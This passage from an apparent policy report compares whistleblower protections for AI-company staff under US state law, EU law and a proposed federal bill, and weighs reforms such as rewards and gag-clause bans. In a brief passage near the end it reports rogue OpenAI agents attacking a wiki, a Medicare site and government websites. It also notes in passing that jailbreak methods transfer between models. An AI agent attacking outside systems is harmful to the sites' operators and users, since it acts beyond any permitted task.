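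Employees in New York lose little from the omission, because the state's general law already protects them better than SB 53 would. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the law, which has been in force in its present form since January 2022. Section 740 protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It requires no minimum number of deaths or particular kind of weapon, and it applies whatever the person's job. The researcher, her colleague who builds the shopping feature, and the battery engineer would all qualify in New York.

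The law's definition of an employee includes former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. Retaliation includes harm to a former employee's future career, which should cover blacklisting. A whistleblower may go to a supervisor or to a public body, which can be Congress, a state legislature, a court, the police or any kind of government agency.

Before going to a public body, however, the researcher normally has to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and will do nothing. She could probably go straight to the state if the release were two days away, but if it were six months away and she had told nobody, she could lose her protection by writing to a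 senator first.

New York's law is also weaker than California's once a case reaches court. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and the text does not require clear and convincing evidence. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury, her job back, lost pay and, if the company acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. But a judge can order her to pay the company's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact.

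The RAISE Act will indirectly strengthen this older law from January. A company that breaks its own safety framework or hides an incident will be breaking New York law, and employees can report that under section 740. The Act also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, so an employee could report to it too.

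### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a violation of the Act or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the internal reporting duties as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law, but California's SB 53 already required an anonymous channel.

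The Act sets the same catastrophic risk threshold as California's, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The researcher may not need to meet it, because Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, SB 315 does not let individuals sue under the Act itself but amends the general law to protect reports of violations. An employee who wanted to go to court would therefore probably use the general law.

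Connecticut's SB 5 also copies the Californian template. The bill's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, three months before companies have to provide anonymous channels.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a general EU law from 2019, to people who report breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen's January 2026 guide, employees with contracts under EU law would gain enforceable protection against retaliation in August 2026. The Commission was due to start enforcing its safety rules for the most powerful models in the same month. By January, the European AI Office, which supervises those models, was already accepting reports through an online tool, but until August the Directive would not protect people for reporting breaches of the Act.

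Like section 1102.5, the Directive protects reports of breaches of law, but more of what the researcher might report could be a breach under European law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it calls systemic risks. It presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this group. A company that releases a model with safeguards it knows to be weak may therefore be breaking the Act. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. To be protected, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true, but she would not have to be right about the law.

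The Directive covers contractors, former employees and relatives who might suffer retaliation. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide (Ganz and Koch, 2026), authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will read a report.

Few of the people who build frontier models have contracts under EU law, and Google DeepMind's main office is in London, outside the EU. But a promise that some companies have made to the EU could protect people elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply with the AI Act. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The promise applies even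 if no law has been broken, and its wording is not limited to employees or to Europe. A researcher in San Francisco could cite it, but she might not be able to enforce a promise that her employer made to European regulators. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies in another way.

### The federal bill

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House), which would give employees across the United States the same basic rights. Senator Grassley introduced the Senate bill with three other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House version also has sponsors from both parties.

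The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security weaknesses that might let a foreign country steal a model, which is close to what Saunders described. They could make these reports to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement or Congress.

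The law protecting federal whistleblowers has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for three decades, so judges have had time to decide what it means. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think it would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. The researcher's disclosure should qualify for protection because she has test results for an existing model. Coxon's prediction that companies under pressure would eventually cut corners probably would not. Bullock and Arnold consider the limit sensible because a law that protected every disclosure would let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to a competitor.

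Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording on a failure to respond appropriately, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The researcher would have to prove both that the model was dangerous and that the company's response was inadequate. If the company had added a pop-up warning about chemical safety, it could argue that it had responded and that she therefore had no protection. The argument might fail, but she could not know that when deciding whether to report. The objection is strong because she and the company disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

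The federal bill covers reports of legal violations only if the law broken is federal. An employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety framework would be reporting a breach of California law, so the bill would not protect that report unless it also revealed a substantial danger.

Employees who won would get their jobs back, damages, and double their lost pay with interest. Courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as lost pay, and engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. If unvested equity does not count, double pay for a year would be about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned anyway. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

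They would also add protection for people on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. They propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue; the bill has no fine for retaliation. The SEC's rule makes it unlawful to write a gag clause, but the bill would only stop a company from enforcing one against a protected report.

Until Congress acts, federal law protects AI employees mainly when their concern fits an older statute. For example, a Google researcher could claim protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company had misled shareholders about a model's safety, but not if it had told them the truth.

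### What companies have to offer their own staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, when no law required one. SB 53 now sets a minimum for every large developer. The company must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and send whoever makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. It must also tell covered employees about their legal rights, through a workplace notice or in writing once a year. GAO found that people stay silent because they don't know what they may report, and telling them their rights should help.

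The monthly updates give the researcher a record. If she reports a danger in February and the company tells her in March and April only that the matter is under review, she has good evidence that internal reporting is not working. The quarterly rule makes it hard for directors to claim they never heard about the danger.

An anonymous report may not stay anonymous, however. If only 20 people had access to the nerve agent tests, managers could probably guess who wrote it, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them to find out. The law also calls for a "reasonable" process without specifying who should run the channel. The company's lawyers could run it, although their duty is to the company.

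SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. If a junior tester misreads a result, reports it sincerely and is fired when his manager works out who made the report, he may have no claim, even though he used the channel as the law intended.

SB 53 does not require companies to publish these internal policies. Signatories of the EU's code promise to make their policies readily available to workers and to remind workers of them every year. The code mentions a website only as one way to make them available. Koch's organisation is campaigning to persuade companies to publish their policies. If companies do not publish them, someone weighing a job offer cannot compare how two companies would treat a warning.

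### The same warning in five places

The table applies each set of rules to the researcher's warning about the nerve agent, and then to the same warning from people in different positions. The Illinois entries combine SB 315 with the state's general law.

| | Researcher, with no clear breach of law | Contractor | Former employee | Person who goes to the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if her job covers such risks and the danger meets the catastrophic risk test | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Unclear | Not protected |
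| New York | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected if an individual with no employees | Protected | Not protected |
| Illinois | Protected if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific | Unclear | Unclear | Not protected |
| European Union, due from August 2026 | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Protected | Protected | Protected if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent |
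| Federal bill, not yet law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

A contractor in California could run the same tests as an employee, give the same warning and lose the contract without any claim under SB 53. Outside evaluators are in an even worse position. They often work for an independent organisation that tests models in partnership with the developer, so the developer does not employ them. The federal bill would not cover them either, as Gitau and colleagues read it, although these evaluators may be the first to notice that a company has reported only its best results.

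New York's law addresses at least some of the risks that former employees still face. SB 53 defines a covered employee by job responsibilities and doesn't mention former employees, so a court would have to decide whether they count. It does forbid a company to make a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, and this should cover an exit agreement signed on the last day. But it doesn't forbid a clause against criticising the company in public. OpenAI's 2024 agreement might have complied with SB 53 if it had included one more sentence allowing reports to the authorities, and Kokotajlo would still have had to choose between his equity and his right to criticise the company.

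None of the American laws in the table protects someone who takes the warning to a journalist. Campaigners have not settled whether to ask for such protection. Gitau and colleagues, including Koch, want Congress to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch's guide, published the same month, advises against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. If the researcher called a reporter the night before the release, she would be relying on the reporter to keep her name secret, as the people who spoke to Mills in November did.

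## What made earlier warnings effective, and does it apply to AI companies?

Insiders who warned about cigarettes, medicines and reactors had very different effects on regulation, and legal protection explains little of the difference. At an AI company, protecting the job of a researcher who reports a dangerous model does not necessarily stop the model's release. The table compares seven cases on six features that might explain more of the difference. The last column is a rough judgement.

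| Case | Documents or opinion | Corroboration | Recipient with power to act | Law to enforce | Recent accident | Protection | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco insiders | Documents and experiments | Each other and company files | Congress and courts | Disputed | None | Mostly private help | Large on the facts, indirect on the law |
| Franklin, Neurontin | First-hand account of sales methods | Federal investigation | Justice Department | Yes | None | Court seal | Large |
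| Thakur, Ranbaxy | Findings from company records | FDA inspections | FDA | Yes | None | False name, then court seal | Large |
| Graham, Vioxx | Study of patient records | Merck's own trial | Senate | No | Drug withdrawn weeks earlier | Federal job and a senator's support | Some |
| GE engineers and Pollard | Mostly opinion, some specific defects | Partial | Congress and the NRC | Yes, but the NRC had accepted the designs | Browns Ferry fire | No statute | Small |
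| Galatis, Millstone | Heat calculations | Several consultants | NRC | Yes | None | Section 211 | Large, after three years |
| Sugaoka, TEPCO | First-hand account of hidden cracks | General Electric's files | Japan's regulator | Yes | Deaths at Tokaimura | New law, but officials revealed his name | Large, after two years |

### What the effective warnings had in common

In the five cases with a large effect, the insider knew something specific that other people could check, and someone checked it. The engineers of 1976 also described some specific defects, but listeners had to trust their judgement on their main claim, that an accident was certain. Graham's evidence was good, but Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx because of another trial.

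Warnings backed by good evidence also failed, sometimes for years. Williams found no one to take his documents until a lawyer needed them for a lawsuit. Galatis had calculations, consultants who agreed with him and a regulator with the power to shut the plant, and he still waited three years. Sugaoka's letter achieved little until General Electric began to cooperate. In each case the insider and the evidence stayed much the same while something else changed, so we can learn more from these delays than from comparing different insiders, such as Franklin and Pollard. Usually, someone with power had acquired a reason to use it. But other things were changing too. When Williams met Scruggs in 1994, for example, Mississippi was already preparing to sue.

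Most of the effective insiders could point to a law the company had broken, so officials could act without waiting for a new law. Pollard could point to the NRC's own criteria, but the NRC had already decided the design was good enough.

Some warnings that followed recent accidents had strong effects, and others had weak ones. An accident makes politicians listen, but it also gives them a reason to act without the insider. Legal protection for insiders is even less connected to a warning's effect. Section 211 covered Galatis but did not make the NRC act, while the tobacco insiders had almost no help from any statute. Protection may matter more at an earlier stage, because people who stay silent for lack of it don't appear among these cases.

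### How much seven cases can prove

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those combinations. That is too few to separate the effect of documents from the effect of a powerful recipient.

The way these cases became known is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 insiders give warnings, 100 of them change a regulation, and 90 of those 100 have documents. Whether this is evidence that documents help depends on how many of the 900 unsuccessful insiders also had them. If 810 did, the chance of success is 10 per cent with or without documents. If only 300 did, the chance is 23 per cent with them and under 2 per cent without. A collection of famous cases covers only the successful insiders, so it can't show which is true.

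Beri and Baker's 30 cases have the same bias. To reduce it, they looked at colleagues who had kept quiet and compared each whistleblower's first report with the last, since many people report several times before anyone responds. Both comparisons help, but even the failed reports in their data came from people who eventually succeeded.

Galatis's case is enough on its own to show that evidence, expert agreement, a law and a specialist regulator do not guarantee a prompt response, even together. The tobacco cases show that a warning can work without a whistleblower statute.

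### Evidence and outside testers

AI companies produce the kind of record that helped earlier insiders: test results tied to a specific model and date. Most public warnings since 2024 have nonetheless been closer to the engineers' testimony than to Williams's documents. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that staff at Google and Meta also signed the July petition. The petition confirms that the worry is widespread but does not confirm any particular event.

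Insiders may also fail to find each other. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes Boeing employees who had each noticed safety hazards but did not know about the others, so the company could deal with each complaint separately. Something similar could happen at an AI company that divides sensitive work among small teams.

Outside testers could supply some of the missing corroboration. Northeast called in consultants only after Galatis had complained, but some organisations already test frontier models before release. Bommasani and colleagues value such testers for their independence and for the number and variety of people who could take part. But testers are less independent when the company controls their access. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research even on publicly available models, and in March 2024 more than 350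 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such research.

The staff who deal with outside testers can be vulnerable too. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary, recounts that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in late September 2026 in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

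OpenAI gave a different reason. It accused the three of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

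These statements do not settle who is right. A company has to be able to stop staff from passing secrets to outsiders, and an agreement to work with evaluators does not entitle the evaluators to everything. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues may conclude that speaking frankly to an evaluator is risky. After a similar event at a reactor, the NRC could send a chilling effect letter, but the accord OpenAI signed is voluntary, and President Trump called it only "morally binding".

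### Information that is dangerous to publish

AI companies have a better case for secrecy than the tobacco companies had. The University of California could put Williams's papers online because they embarrassed a company without helping anyone make a weapon. The researcher's test records might explain how to get a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Bommasani and colleagues note that a method for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so publishing such a method could weaken the safeguards on several models. AI companies also have training methods that rivals and foreign governments would like to copy.

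Wilson and colleagues answer that an insider can often explain a danger without revealing a secret. A finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the company's testing method is. When the details are necessary, the insider can give them to the government privately. Similarly, a US rule on hazardous chemicals requires employers to share trade secrets with people investigating an incident, though employers may ask for a confidentiality agreement.

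Wilson and colleagues also say that few whistleblowers are known to have harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In the known cases, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company may keep a damaging leak quiet, and a frontier model is worth far more to a thief than most trade secrets.

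A secure place to report could help both AI companies and whistleblowers. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a draft of California's expert report, argues that a dedicated government office would make leaks to competitors less likely and give whistleblowers more confidence that someone will use their information. But companies would need to trust the government's security, because an office that held evidence about the weaknesses of every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

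### No specialist regulator

Franklin and Thakur took their warnings to agencies that already knew how to investigate drug companies and had laws to enforce. No US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. If the researcher sends her results to California's attorney general, the office needs someone who can understand them and legal grounds to act. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives reports about AI to have technical experts on hand. They think having an agency with the power to act matters as much as whistleblower protection.

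Independent audits could provide some of the expertise. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft, has sections on independent audits and protection for AI whistleblowers. Combining them makes sense because an insider could tell an auditor which records to request, much as Wigand apparently did for the FDA. An auditor who confirms a danger would still need someone else to stop the release.

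Insiders' warnings can work without a specialist regulator. The tobacco insiders had none, and they reached Congress and the courts instead. A specialist agency can also grow used to a dangerous practice, as the NRC did with the fuel moves at Millstone, or give an insider's name to the company, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. But going through Congress and the courts is slow. Fifteen years passed between DeNoble's testimony and the law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, and AI companies will replace their current models many times over a period that long.

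### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Cigarettes and Vioxx had already made many people ill when insiders testified about them. The nuclear engineers who resigned in 1976, by contrast, were predicting an accident, and officials could reply that existing precautions were enough. AI insiders who predict human extinction are in a similar position, and they have less operating experience to draw on.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should also consider modelling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. They cite computer security as an example. Researchers had described the weaknesses of networked computers for years before 1988, when a student's program got out of his control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of the machines on the internet within a day. Officials then dealt with incidents one at a time until the insecure design was too widespread to replace.

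The example is a good argument for early action, but it has the same flaw as a list of famous whistleblowers, because people remember the predictions that came true. A government that acted on every plausible forecast would restrict many useful products that never hurt anyone. The companies can fairly say that withholding a model because of a mistaken warning also does harm, for example by slowing medical research.

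The incidents of 2026 have given the disagreement concrete examples. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Koch, who campaigns for AI whistleblowers, lists attacks by rogue OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. These incidents are closer to the Browns Ferry fire than to Vioxx, since they revealed a weakness before a catastrophe. Koch says OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

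An insider who knows about an undisclosed incident has evidence much closer to Thakur's than to Coxon's. The incident has a date and a victim, whose records may confirm it. If the law required the company to report the incident, the insider can also point to a violation without having to persuade anyone about the future.

### Equity and a small labour market

Few insiders in the older cases had as much money at stake as AI staff do. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity when its shares began trading in November (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early staff must hold far more than recent recruits.

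Anthropic's share sale, completed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), partly removes the problem of equity that staff cannot sell. Once the initial restrictions end, employees can sell vested shares on the open market without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. At the end of the first week of trading, insiders still had billions of shares they could not sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee who loses her job may also lose her unvested shares, whether or not the company is public.

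Going public also means Anthropic's staff can now use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections if they report that the company has misled shareholders about safety. It also gives short sellers a reason to look for bad news about the company. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, short sellers exposed almost as many frauds as employees did.

Wealth could make some insiders more willing to speak out. Someone with $10 million in shares she can sell does not need her next salary. Kokotajlo and Coxon both gave up or risked equity to speak freely, but colleagues who stayed quiet while waiting for their shares to vest would not have made the news.

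The labour market also has conflicting effects. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Beri and Baker point out that the people who work on them often know each other socially. So a reputation for disloyalty could follow someone from job to job, as Galatis feared in nuclear power. But companies also compete fiercely for experienced researchers. Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This competition gives researchers bargaining power that engineers at Millstone lacked, though a company may be less eager to hire someone who has publicly criticised a rival.

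Retaliation against such valuable staff may be less visible than dismissal. In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A researcher could stop getting enough computing power for her experiments, and might struggle to prove why.

### An AI whistleblower office

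Beri and Baker propose a single government office for the whole AI industry, which would receive reports, investigate them and pay rewards. It would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, protect its systems against hackers, and employ enough people to read the reports. They cite complaints that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. The office could offer special visas to informants from abroad and witness protection to people threatened with violence. It might also help enforce limits on chip exports and, eventually, international agreements on AI.

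The proposal deals well with several failures in the older cases. An office that hears from every company could connect reports from people who do not know about each other, which the Boeing employees could not do for themselves. It could also build the expertise that a general prosecutor lacks. But as Beri and Baker define it, the office handles information about wrongdoing. Unless Congress also gave it rules to enforce and the power to demand records, it might acknowledge a report from the researcher with the nerve agent results but take no further action.

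The evidence for the details is weaker than the ten recommendations suggest. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have led to a reward, so the case for rewards rests mostly on the SEC's record, experiments and economic theory. Beri and Baker warn against starting with a very generous whistleblower programme, because AI companies could cite it as a reason to resist audits. They suggest gradually expanding the range of laws the programme covers.

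Congress has been considering a narrower version for chip smuggling. The Senate unanimously passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for illegal exports, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Mike Rounds' office. The government would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. In its *Issue Brief* on the bill, IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself and notes that the SEC programme on which it is modelled has helped to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

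This approach suits chip smuggling much better than model safety. An illegal export breaks a clear rule, and Rounds's office cites reports of smuggling networks whose deals exceeded $100 million, so the fines could be large. The programme would usefully test whether AI insiders respond to rewards, but not whether an office can judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Why a share of the fine is not enough

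California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for a breach. If an AI whistleblower office matched the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, an insider would receive at most $300,000, which is small compared with the pay at a frontier AI company.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent of a $1 million fine | $300,000 |
| The same reward with a one in seven chance of success | About $43,000 |
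| A year's equity for a typical Anthropic engineer | $245,000 to $317,000 |
| Three years' equity at that rate | $735,000 to $950,000 |
| Equity Kokotajlo risked | Nearly $2 million |

The one in seven is the success rate among claims for SEC awards that received a final decision in fiscal 2025. The engineer's equity comes from the pay figures collected by Gitau and colleagues. The table excludes the average of $44 million per Anthropic employee because employees normally keep vested shares even after a dismissal. The engineer would usually lose only the unvested shares, but even a guaranteed reward of $300,000 would replace only about a year's worth of them.

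Raising the percentage would not solve this. Even the whole $1 million would be about half of what Kokotajlo risked, and Beri and Baker explain that a reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise, an insider and a company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the profit.

Larger fines would help more. The fine would have to be about $6.7 million for a 30 per cent reward to reach $2 million. If the insider had only a one in seven chance of the reward, the fine would have to be about $47 million for the expected value to reach $2 million. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for retaliation. If a law applied the same penalty to safety breaches, a company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million and the insider could receive $15 million.

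Rewards of that size would attract more false reports, and a company could more easily portray a sincere insider as greedy. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm if the office seldom acts on them, though somebody still has to read them. A reward doesn't need to replace everything an insider gives up, since most of the whistleblowers they studied had a moral motive. But, as with the SEC's rewards, an insider would receive nothing if the company had broken no law.

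### Confidential advice and a test based on danger

Confidential advice is the cheapest of the proposals. Beri and Baker suggest that the office include a body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. Outside government, Koch's organisation already runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets AI staff anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. A similar service could have helped a battery engineer who was unsure what three fires in 200 prove.

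Advice could help people who stay quiet because they are uncertain or misunderstand their contracts. But the researcher may have to describe her results to get useful help, which could breach her confidentiality agreement unless the law protects that conversation. An official adviser who wrongly told her that she had no case might also silence her more effectively than her manager could.

A legal test based on danger, like the ones in New York and Illinois, would let an insider report without finding a violation. Bullock and Arnold point out that railway workers already have similar protection. Companies can object that "danger" is vague and that researchers disagree about AI risks in good faith, so almost any internal dispute could become a legal claim. The requirements that the danger be specific and the belief in it reasonable address much of this objection.

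Some campaigners also want to protect reports that a company has broken its own public promises. Wilson and colleagues favour this because there are few binding rules on AI. Bullock and Arnold agree that such reports matter but oppose making a broken promise a condition of protection, because that would give companies a reason to promise less. A test based on danger avoids that problem, and it would have covered more of the warnings since 2024 than any other proposal.

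Ganz and Koch add that in some states, an employer can argue that a person whose job is to find dangers was only doing that job when she reported one, and so was not a whistleblower. A law that accepted this argument would not protect safety teams, the people most likely to know about dangers.

### Gag clauses, equity and contractors

Congress could copy the SEC's rule and forbid companies from imposing contracts that discourage reports. Gitau and colleagues would apply the ban to any agreement that staff could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. An honest company would have to do little more than clarify its contracts, and its trade secrets would remain protected from competitors. The companies' best objection is that they cannot predict how a nervous employee will read a clause. A standard sentence, like the one federal agencies must put in their own agreements, would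 remove most of that uncertainty.

Explicitly protecting equity would make the existing remedies more realistic. Gitau and colleagues report that a court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options were not wages. They argue that an award of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They suggest that a court could let a whistleblower's shares vest early, which would work partly as a reward.

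Courts have hesitated partly because nobody knows what unvested shares will be worth. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, so a holder of 10,000 shares would have lost $232,000. A court could avoid choosing a valuation date by ordering the company to hand over the shares themselves, but it would still have to guess how long the employee would have stayed.

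Contractors and outside testers need protection because they may see the same evidence as employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to California's law narrowed who could qualify for protection. Gitau and colleagues argue that wider coverage has precedent. Federal law already protects employees of government contractors, and the Supreme Court has extended Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work for a public company's contractors.

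Bommasani and colleagues accept that covering more people would improve accountability but note that companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Companies may also worry about testers who work for several rivals. Protecting only reports made to the government would address that concern. A harder problem is that a tester has no job at the AI company for a court to restore. The company could also punish the tester's whole organisation by refusing it access to the next model, so protection would have to cover both organisations and individuals, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

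### Telling the government and warning the public

Reports to the government can have broad protection because the government can keep them confidential. Franklin and Thakur both got results by reporting to the government, though the seal on Franklin's lawsuit also kept his allegations from doctors.

Publicity has mattered most when officials failed to act. Galatis got further after he filed a public petition and newspapers picked up the story. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting AI insiders who go public after official channels fail, or when those channels would clearly be useless. The protection would not cover disclosures of classified information.

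The risk is that the insider alone would decide whether the channels had failed and whether the material was safe to publish. If the researcher wrongly judged her test records safe and they contained instructions for a nerve agent, nobody could take them back once they were published. A narrower rule could protect her for saying publicly that the model is dangerous and that the attorney general has the evidence, but not for releasing the records. Journalists and legislators could then ask the attorney general what the office had done about it.

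A company's interest in security can justify a confidentiality agreement, but not a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism even when it reveals no secret. An attacker learns nothing from hearing that a former employee distrusts the management. Companies may reply that unfair criticism can frighten customers and investors, but they can answer it publicly, as OpenAI did after the October dismissals, and sue over false statements that damage them.
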